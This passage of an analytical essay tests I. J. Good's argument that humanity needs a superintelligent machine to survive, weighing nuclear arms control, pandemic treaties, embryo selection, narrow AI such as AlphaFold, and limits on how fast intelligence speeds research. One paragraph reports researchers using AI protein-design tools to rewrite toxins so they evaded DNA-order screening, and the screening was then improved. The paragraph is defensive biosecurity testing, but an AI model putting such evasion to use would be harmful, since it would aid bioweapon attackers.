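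There is also an invention problem, because failure to coordinate can turn a problem people know how to solve into one they may not know how to solve. To bring warming back to 1.5°C this century, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently. That is about eight years' worth of emissions, and UNEP is not certain that removing it is possible, the Mail & Guardian reports. Delay makes the task harder, since every five years of emissions at the current level add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

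### Nuclear war

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual assessment by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The total was around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, so governments evidently know how to reduce it. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while the deployment of new ones is speeding up.

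New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). It expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Putin offered to keep to the central limits while the two sides worked out a successor, and President Trump declined. Accepting the offer would not have required a new idea. The American government wanted a wider agreement that included China, which is a defensible aim, but by December 2026 it had not begun negotiations with either country.

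The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, where they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, says these countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on arms control. China argues that the two states with much larger arsenals should reduce theirs first. *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, says China suspended earlier talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

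The main obstacle is poor coordination, which distrust makes worse. Each state would be safer if all reduced their arsenals, but a state that cut its own while others cheated might be unable to defend itself against them.

Eliminating nuclear weapons would be harder than reducing them. When each side has thousands of warheads, ten hidden ones make little difference, but in a disarmed world the owner of ten could threaten everyone else. Nobody has a reliable way to show that a large country has hidden none. Nor can anyone confidently predict how leaders will behave in a crisis. India and Pakistan both took steps to avoid escalation when they fought in May 2025, but Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warns that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate information or act rationally in a nuclear crisis. Filling these gaps in knowledge would do little good while governments decline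 agreements they already know how to make.

### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a disease that someone has deliberately made more dangerous. As with natural pandemics, one obstacle to stopping it is getting countries to share information and medicine. WHO records that its member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. They postponed the hardest part, an annex under which countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators had still not finished the annex in November 2026 and were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

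Under the draft, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their production during a pandemic. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) attributes the deadlock to conflicting interests among developing countries, the United States and richer European countries, and says governments cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is complete. In Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026), WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, says the world developed COVID-19 vaccines in record time but left too many countries waiting while others received much more than they needed.

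A deliberate attack is harder to prevent, because the attacker can choose a disease that has no vaccine, and nobody can foresee which small group will try. Defenders would need to detect an unfamiliar pathogen before it spreads far, then produce a treatment or block transmission faster than anyone has yet managed. They have promising methods for parts of this, but not a complete defense.

Monitoring is also difficult. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program while belonging to it. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it argued that inspections would not catch cheats. The objection had some force, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. Of the three unsolved threats, this is probably the one where a correct answer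 would help most, but governments would still have to pay for the defenses and allow the inspections.

### Technologies nobody has invented yet

So far a skeptic about the second premise has been able to point to solutions that people already have, but the skeptic cannot do this for a danger that does not yet exist. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. A few angry people could then have destroyed cities without a government's resources. Nobody could have known in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

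The worry that people cannot foresee future dangers has some historical support. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford publicly dismissed the idea of getting useful power from splitting atoms. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterward. In 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Rutherford was one of the leading physicists of his time and did not foresee his own field's most dangerous application, so people today may be no better at naming the dangers of 2060.

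Prediction is clearly a bottleneck, and perhaps understanding is too. But it is doubtful how much a superior mind could help with prediction. Foreseeing a weapon in enough detail to prepare a defense requires working out much of how to build it. A machine that did this would be partly inventing the weapon, and would need to keep what it found secret. Bostrom's proposed remedies also depend mostly on coordination. He argues that a world facing technologies that would by default destroy civilization would need much stronger policing to stop individuals from using them and much stronger global governance to stop states. He acknowledges that both would create serious dangers.

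The second premise might well be true of some future technology, but we cannot show whether it is, because nobody can examine a problem before it exists. The table gives the diagnosis for each threat.

| Threat | Where it stands | Main bottleneck | Other bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Nearly all found; deflection tested once | Prediction, now mostly overcome | Motivation to fund the search for smaller ones |
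| Ozone loss | Treaty in force; the layer is recovering | Understanding, then coordination | Invention of substitutes |
| Smallpox | Eradicated in 1980 | Coordination | Invention of a heat-stable vaccine |
| Climate change | Pledges fall far short of the goals | Coordination | Motivation; invention of large-scale carbon removal |
| Nuclear war | No treaty limits on the largest arsenals | Coordination | Prediction of crises; invention of ways to verify disarmament |
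| Engineered pandemics | Partial defenses; agreement unfinished | Invention and coordination | Prediction of attacks |
| Technologies not yet invented | Unknown | Prediction | Understanding; coordination |

### Is the shortage one of ideas?

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon would object to how the table separates ideas from politics. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) he defines ingenuity as the ideas people apply to practical technical and social problems. Designing a drought-resistant crop takes technical ingenuity, but it depends on courts, markets and research institutes, which take social ingenuity to design. Homer-Dixon considers social ingenuity more basic. He argues that the need for ingenuity has grown as societies have become more complex, more tightly connected and faster, and that the supply has not always kept up. He calls the shortfall an *ingenuity gap*.

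The best case for the second premise is probably that problems could arrive faster than people can deal with them, even if each one is within human ability, just as a competent doctor can be overwhelmed by too many patients. This also explains why clever people in well-funded institutions might fail at something like pandemic defense.

The ingenuity gap is hard to measure. There is no unit of ingenuity, so the evidence consists mainly of cases in which societies coped badly, and they may have done so for other reasons. Homer-Dixon also counts putting ideas into practice as part of supplying them, so if a legislature blocked a good climate policy for ten years, the delay would contribute to an ingenuity gap even though the idea was there from the start. We can use the concept to describe how societies fail, but not to determine whether thinking harder would have prevented the failure.

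In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning, contrast "tame" problems, such as a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, such as poverty. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on the solution they favor. Someone who favors an economic program may describe poverty as a lack of jobs, while someone who favors schooling may describe it as a lack of skills. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule by which planners could know they have finished. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and every attempt changes the situation, so planners cannot try again from the same starting point.

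Many threats to survival are wicked in this sense. People disagree about whether climate change is a problem of energy technology, of consumption or of justice between rich and poor countries, so they also disagree about what would count as solving it. Some writers take this as evidence that humans cannot solve such problems.

But Rittel and Webber's analysis weakens Good's argument at least as much as it supports it. It gives some reason to accept the second premise, but also some reason to doubt the fourth, that the machine would find solutions. A better mind might cope better with a problem that is hard because it has a very large number of interacting parts, but if the problem is hard because people want different things, there may be no correct answer to find. A superintelligence could list the consequences of each policy more fully than any planner, but it could not discover, as it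 might discover a proof, how much weight to give a Bangladeshi farmer's house against a Polish miner's job.

### Moral motivation

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that the main obstacle is human moral psychology, which developed in small groups with simple technology. People care most about family and acquaintances and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and hardly responsible at all for harm to which millions of others also contribute. This psychology worked tolerably well when nobody could affect strangers on the other side of the world, but it works badly for dealing with greenhouse gases and even worse for dealing with weapons that let a few people kill millions.

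Their view is almost the opposite of Good's. In a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, they warn that making people more intelligent would speed up science and put powerful weapons within reach of more people, so intelligence without better motives might make a catastrophe more likely. They propose *moral enhancement*, which means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice through education and, if researchers can find safe methods, through drugs or genetic changes.

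Experiments on *scope neglect* seem to support their description. Scope neglect is the tendency for concern to grow little, or not at all, as the number of lives at stake grows. In the best-known study, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Three groups read that about 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, died this way each year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the average by a tenth.

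Critics point out that the study also gave the deaths as a percentage of all the birds, and even 200,000 was only about 2 percent, so people may reasonably have thought that all three versions described a small problem. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson listed many later surveys in which people offered more for larger benefits, and he blamed the famous failures to find this partly on poor survey design. But the increases are often much less than proportional, so the evidence better supports the milder claim that concern grows too slowly than the claim that it does not grow at all.

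In a related 2007 paper, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much money after reading about one named hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But when Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the work with about a thousand participants in 2023, they found no such difference.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. If humanity's continuation matters most, the larger difference is between the last two, because the surviving 20 percent could recover, while extinction is permanent. Only about a quarter of participants in the basic version judged that difference to be larger. The share rose when the experimenters asked participants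 to consider the long-term consequences, and rose further when the experimenters told them that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. Many people therefore seem to overlook the long run unless reminded of it, which is easier to change than indifference.

Persson and Savulescu are probably right that weak concern for strangers and later generations makes every threat in the table harder to deal with. Their remedy, moral enhancement, is less convincing. They admit that effective biomedical methods do not yet exist, and a defender of Good could reply that a superior machine might invent them. Oxytocin, a hormone they discuss as a possible aid to trust, shows how difficult it could be to find methods that work. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2011 that it increased favoritism toward people's own group, and later researchers have questioned whether its effects on trust are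 real.

Some coordination problems would also remain even if people had better motives. Two leaders who cared deeply about each other's citizens would still hesitate to disarm if neither could be sure of the other's intentions, or of who would be in power next.

### Can better bargains be invented?

A defender of the second premise can reply that coordination can itself require invention. Countries often fail to cooperate because nobody has worked out an arrangement that makes cooperation safe and worthwhile for each of them. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because it included trade restrictions that reduced what countries gained by staying out. If a human committee could invent that, perhaps a superintelligence could invent equivalents for carbon emissions and nuclear weapons.

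One such invention could help inspectors verify disarmament. They need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner will not let them see how it works. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to do this. The owner secretly preloads sets of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that neutrons would make after passing through a genuine warhead. The inspectors then choose at random which set to use on which object. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design, while a fake is likely to produce irregularities. Before someone thought of this, inspectors seemed unable to confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning too much about its design.

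The economist William Nordhaus did something similar for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, countries that agree on a minimum carbon price charge a modest tariff on all imports from countries that don't. The tariff makes most regions better off joining. The model produces almost no lasting cooperation without it, for the reason given in the hundred-country example.

War is costly for both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders miss it. First, each side has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to exaggerate them. Second, a side may be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain once the balance of power shifts in its favor. Better monitoring and cleverer mediation can reduce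 the first problem. They help less with the second, since everyone may understand the situation perfectly and still have no way to bind a future government. An inventive treaty can make cheating slower, more visible or less profitable, but states have to be willing to enforce it.

Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain why so many existing inventions go unused. Nobody has built a treaty around the warhead test. No group of countries has adopted Nordhaus's full scheme, although the European Union's new carbon charge on certain imports resembles part of it. On nuclear weapons, the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with small steps. The United States, Russia and China could agree to warn one another before missile launches, and China could set up a crisis center like those the other two have. Both measures are well tested, so progress on them is evidently not limited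 by a lack of ideas. A shared promise to keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed launchers would be far more ambitious, and it could become unstable without formal verification.

The defender is right that better institutional ideas would help, and that some of them will be hard to find. This supports the weak conclusion, that AI could be useful, more than it supports the second premise. Unlike with most technical solutions, the parties to a treaty have to understand it well enough to accept it, defend it at home and notice when someone breaks it. An arrangement too complicated for any government to follow would probably not hold. People may be slow to find a workable bargain, but they can generally recognize one, which suggests that a superior machine could help mainly by finding one faster.

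## Raising human problem-solving without a superior machine

Good's third premise is that only a superior machine would raise human ability enough in time. But people could organize themselves better, enhance their own intelligence biologically, build single-task AI systems, or avoid creating some of the dangers in the first place. The speed of each method matters as much as its effectiveness, because one that takes fifty years would not help against a threat ten years away.

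### Is human research slowing down?

The premise would be more plausible if human research were already struggling, and some economists think it is. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. For computer chips, the economists estimated the number of researchers from companies' research spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research on crop yields and medicine.

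The main objection is that this standard is demanding. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling it meant adding 2,300 more, while doubling a chip with five billion means adding another five billion. If we count transistors added instead of the percentage increase, each researcher now achieves vastly more than one did in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions the benchmark. Research hasn't stalled on either measure. Bloom and colleagues say growth has continued because rising effort made up for falling productivity. That can't go on forever unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

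One possible cause of the decline is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones (2008) tested this idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999 in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. He found the ages of about 55,000 inventors by matching their names and zip codes to a public website of birthdays. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Lone inventors also became more specialized, switching fields less often between patents. Teams were larger where a patent rested on a longer chain of earlier patents, as we would expect if people cope with more knowledge by dividing it up.

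Jones warns that the inventors whose ages he found are not a random sample. *Against the burden of knowledge* offers other explanations for falling productivity, suggesting that it may be getting harder to turn ideas into products, or that scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive. It also doubts that researchers must learn every old idea before finding a new one. A commenter on the piece replied that whoever develops a new theory must still master the current one to show why the new one is better. This seems right for people at the frontier, but it doesn't rule out wasteful institutions. If they are much of the problem, the remedy is to reform them, which doesn't require a superior machine.

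The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues more broadly in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. They tend to use the least demanding solutions first, so each further layer brings a smaller return. Eventually a society has so little to spare that an invasion or a run of bad harvests can bring it down. Tainter uses Rome as evidence. Plunder paid for its early conquests, but the later empire had to defend and administer the same land out of yearly taxes, and its emperors covered the shortfall by putting less silver in the coins.

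Tainter's theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of a society's complexity or of everything it gets in return. This makes it hard to tell whether falling returns or something else caused a collapse. The eastern half of the Roman Empire was also complex, and it outlasted the western half by nearly a thousand years. Tainter allows that a new source of energy can restore a society's returns for a time. A defender of Good might hope that superintelligence would do the same, but cheaper improvements might too.

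### Groups and institutions

The quickest way to improve human problem-solving may be to combine minds better. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues published experiments on 699 people working in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and the researchers called this general ability *collective intelligence*. It was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence, and it was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation.

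Other psychologists dispute this. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed the data and found little support for a single general ability, while Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new experiments in which members' intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and also found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. Whoever is right, experiments that compare groups on short tasks don't show how much good organization would help with a problem that specialists have failed to solve for years.

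Forecasting tournaments give clearer evidence of improvement. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had teams compete to predict world events. Forecasters gave each event a probability, and the organizers scored them by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores were better. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to an event that happened scored (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while one who gave 50 percent scored 0.25. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the winning team, which Tetlock helped lead, beat a control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

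Several simple methods produced this gain. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent, and people in teams did better than people working alone. The project grouped its best forecasters together and gave their predictions more weight. It also moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, because people who each know different things tend to be too cautious.

An institution could adopt these methods within months. But they work best on questions that are answered soon, because forecasters need to find out when they were wrong. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 of these top forecasters and 80 specialists to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was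 1 percent among the forecasters and 6 percent among the specialists. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

### Enhancing people

In 1962 Good thought that specially bred geniuses might serve instead if machines fell short. The modern version of this idea is *embryo selection*. Prospective parents create several embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), and a clinic tests each one's DNA. The clinic adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a score that predicts a trait. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

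Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. They assumed that genetic differences among siblings produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. In a normal distribution, the best of two embryos would be on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 4.2 points. The best of ten would be 1.54 standard deviations above it, and *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports the paper's figure for that gain as 11.5 points. Going from ten embryos to a hundred would add only about seven more.

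These gains assume that the clinic can read the genetic differences perfectly, which nobody can do. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that even the best possible score of the current kind would explain about 14 percent of the variation in IQ. Such a score has a standard deviation of about 5.6 IQ points in the population and about 4.0 among siblings, who differ less. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would therefore gain about 6 points (4.0 × 1.54). For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

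The scores in use have done worse than this. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. The team also tested height predictions on 28 large families, and the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only seven, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Many IVF patients have only about five embryos, and some embryos fail to implant. After accounting for such losses, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the expected gain from the best score of 2016 at less than one point.

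Small average gains can still matter, because they have a larger effect at the extremes. If a group's average IQ rose by 6 points and the spread stayed the same, about three and a half times as many members would score above 145. But according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF. If a tenth did, the number above 145 in the whole generation would rise by only about a quarter. A child conceived in 2027 would also not start doing research until around 2050. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

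They thought a related method, *iterated embryo selection*, could do much more. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat this many times before any child was born. Each round might take six months or less, whereas a human generation takes decades. Nobody can yet reliably make human sperm and eggs from stem cells, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the method more than ten years away, possibly decades. If it became available in 2037, the first people it produced would begin research in the 2060s.

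Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares nevertheless want people to try something like this. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they say alignment is probably solvable but today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. They suggest making some researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein and giving them years or decades to work on it. These researchers would have ordinary human brains and motives, so nobody would have to solve a new alignment problem before trusting them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit, however, that such a group might try to seize power.

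Like Good, Yudkowsky and Soares think people need better minds to solve a problem of survival, but they want those minds to be human. They say governments must first stop AI companies, because human enhancement is not a way to win a race against them, and they are unsure whether enhancement would work even then. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that they seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

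Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that the work of building a powerful AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe, so more talent might speed up the building more. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) replies with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would presumably not reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. But someone who thinks AI is the main threat could reject the first step, because less intelligent people would take longer to build it. The post's better argument is that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. For example, it is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to make a working reactor.

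### Narrow AI

A narrow AI system can be better than any person at one kind of task without being a general mind. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is probably the best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years.

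The 2020 version of AlphaFold begins by finding sequences in other species that are similar to the protein's own. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one often needs a matching change at the other. A neural network uses these clues to predict the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out.

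AlphaFold became famous through a blind test. Every two years, the organizers of a competition called CASP ask teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. By July 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined in half a century.

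AlphaFold has not replaced those experimenters. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as useful hypotheses. A structure is also only an early step toward a medicine, which still has to go through human trials.

AlphaFold's success depended on a large collection of correct answers, about 170,000 known protein structures, and a clear way to score new ones. Some work on survival is similar, such as finding asteroids in telescope images or designing proteins for vaccines. Preventing nuclear war is different because there is no comparable collection of past crises labeled with the right decisions.

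Narrow systems can create dangers too. Companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins, and many of the new versions got past the checks. The researchers and the companies then improved the screening software to catch about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. People largely fixed this weakness without a superior mind.

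In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that many narrow AI systems could together do everything people want from a superintelligence, without any single agent having all of those abilities. He describes a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited task and budget, including services that help develop new ones. One service might design a vaccine and another look for flaws in the design, and neither would need long-term goals of its own.

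Drexler's proposal doesn't clearly avoid superintelligence, since a complete set of such services might itself be a superintelligence in a safer form. Since 2019, developers have largely moved in the other direction, toward general models that handle many subjects and carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers find it convenient not to divide up the work. Drexler's idea is more useful against the third premise if people build only the services needed to counter a particular threat, well short of a complete set.

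*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes speeding up the development of AI tools for forecasting and judgment, for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for addressing particular risks such as pandemics. Developers could do this by collecting the right data early or giving such projects more computing power. The proposal is plausible, but it mostly concerns tools that have yet to be built and tested.

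In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to advise on world-scale decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. The tools described here would do much the same jobs. A superintelligence might do all of them better, but the third premise holds only if the tools would not do them well enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also rejects the common view that once people align advanced AI, they can leave the remaining problems to it. If some of those problems arrive before aligned AI does, people will have to face them with whatever tools they have.

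### Not creating the danger

People can sometimes avoid having to solve a problem by not creating it. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against building *mirror bacteria*. Amino acids, which make up proteins, exist in left- and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost only the left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones instead, and its other main molecules would also be reversed. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror cells themselves, thought building one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

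Restraint of this kind can start at once, and little is lost when few people want the technology. Defending every species against mirror bacteria might be beyond human ability, but not building the bacteria requires no new science. Human cloning may be similar. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that everyone expected it long ago and that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it.

Restraint is harder when a technology is profitable or gives a military advantage. It also doesn't protect against asteroids, natural diseases, or warheads that countries already have. A single secret program anywhere could defeat a ban on dangerous biological work.

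### Which threats leave no substitute in time?

Humans do not need a mind greater than their own to survive asteroids, since astronomers have found nearly all the largest ones and NASA has shown that it can move a small one. Nor do they need one for climate change or nuclear war, where governments already have useful measures that they decline to take. The sun's slow brightening will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and people have no solution yet, but they have roughly a billion years to find one.

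Misaligned superintelligence is a threat only if someone builds a superintelligence, so it can't by itself be a reason for needing one, even though Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that human researchers cannot solve alignment in time.

An engineered pandemic comes closest to what the premise requires. An attack could happen in any year, long before enhanced people could help, and forecasters are unlikely to predict what a small secret group will do. Screening DNA orders would stop some attackers but not all. Narrow AI might speed up vaccine development, but factories would still have to produce the vaccine. Good masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. Nobody has shown whether these defenses would be enough against the worst attack, and governments have barely tried them on a large scale.

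A technology nobody has invented yet might still be so dangerous, and arrive so suddenly, that neither restraint nor any human defense would work. A superior machine would help only if people had already built and aligned it, and if a defense existed for it to find. That possibility alone is not enough to establish the third premise.

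## What more intelligence can and cannot speed up

Good's fourth premise is that a superior machine would find solutions to the problems that threaten survival. It would have to find them in time, as a cure must arrive before an epidemic ends. A better mind can think faster, but most practical problems also require experiments, construction and other people's consent. How much sooner it would finish depends on how much of the work is thinking.

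### Thinking and experiments

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. In a 2017 essay he argued that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how the human body works just by reading and thinking about the existing scientific literature. Existing data are incomplete and often contradictory, so researchers have to run more experiments, and those can't go faster than cells grow and age. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

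A defender of Good might suggest running the experiments inside a computer. Kelly replies that a simulation can only run faster than the real thing by leaving something out, and researchers must then check against the real thing, at its normal speed, whether the omission mattered. That is true, but such omissions are often harmless. Weather forecasters ignore individual air molecules and still predict the weather early enough to be useful. Biologists don't yet know which details of a cell are safe to ignore. A superior mind might be good at finding out, but it would need experiments to do so.

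Kelly applies the same argument to Good's intelligence explosion. Inventing a better mind probably takes trial and error as well as thought, so a clever machine could not invent a cleverer one by thought alone. This is a reason to expect a slower explosion, but perhaps not a very slow one, because AI experiments run on computers and researchers don't have to wait for anything to grow.

Kelly's claim about the collider is too strong, because scientists don't always notice what they could learn from data they already have. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists adapted from the immune systems of bacteria. He writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks scientists who were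 better at making connections could make hundreds of similar discoveries. But thought alone would not have eliminated the whole delay, because it took an experiment, in 2007, to show that the system protects bacteria against viruses.

Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and Amodei accepts that there are limits to what intelligence can do, so they disagree mainly about how much AI will help. Amodei proposes studying the *marginal returns to intelligence*, or how much being smarter helps with a given task when everything else stays the same. A laboratory with more ideas than equipment may gain little from another genius, just as an air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

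- *The speed of the outside world*: cells, animals and machinery take time to do things, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- *Lack of data*: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity*: no mind can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- *Constraints from humans*: laws, habits and governments hold back some technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
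- *Physical laws*: nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a certain minimum of energy.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits eventually, though not the physical laws. For example, a machine might invent a test on cells in a dish to replace a slower one on live animals, or help people build the collider. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in optimism.

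### How much faster?

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, makes the dispute more exact. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and suppose AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project would take ten years, and AI makes the thinking in it 100 times as fast (*s* = 100). If thinking is 30 percent of the project, AI cuts it from three years to 11 days, but the other seven years remain, so the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. If thinking is 90 percent, the project takes about 13 months, which is about 9 times as fast. Making the thinking infinitely fast would save another 11 days in the first case and 33 in the second.

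By this formula, a tenfold speedup with *s* at 100 requires an *f* of about 0.91. Biology probably falls well short of that, since Amodei says animal experiments can take months and human trials often take years. But his estimate is for a whole field, and laboratories can run many projects at once, so biologists could make ten times as many discoveries a year even if each one took almost as long as before. In an emergency, though, people may need one particular project to finish quickly.

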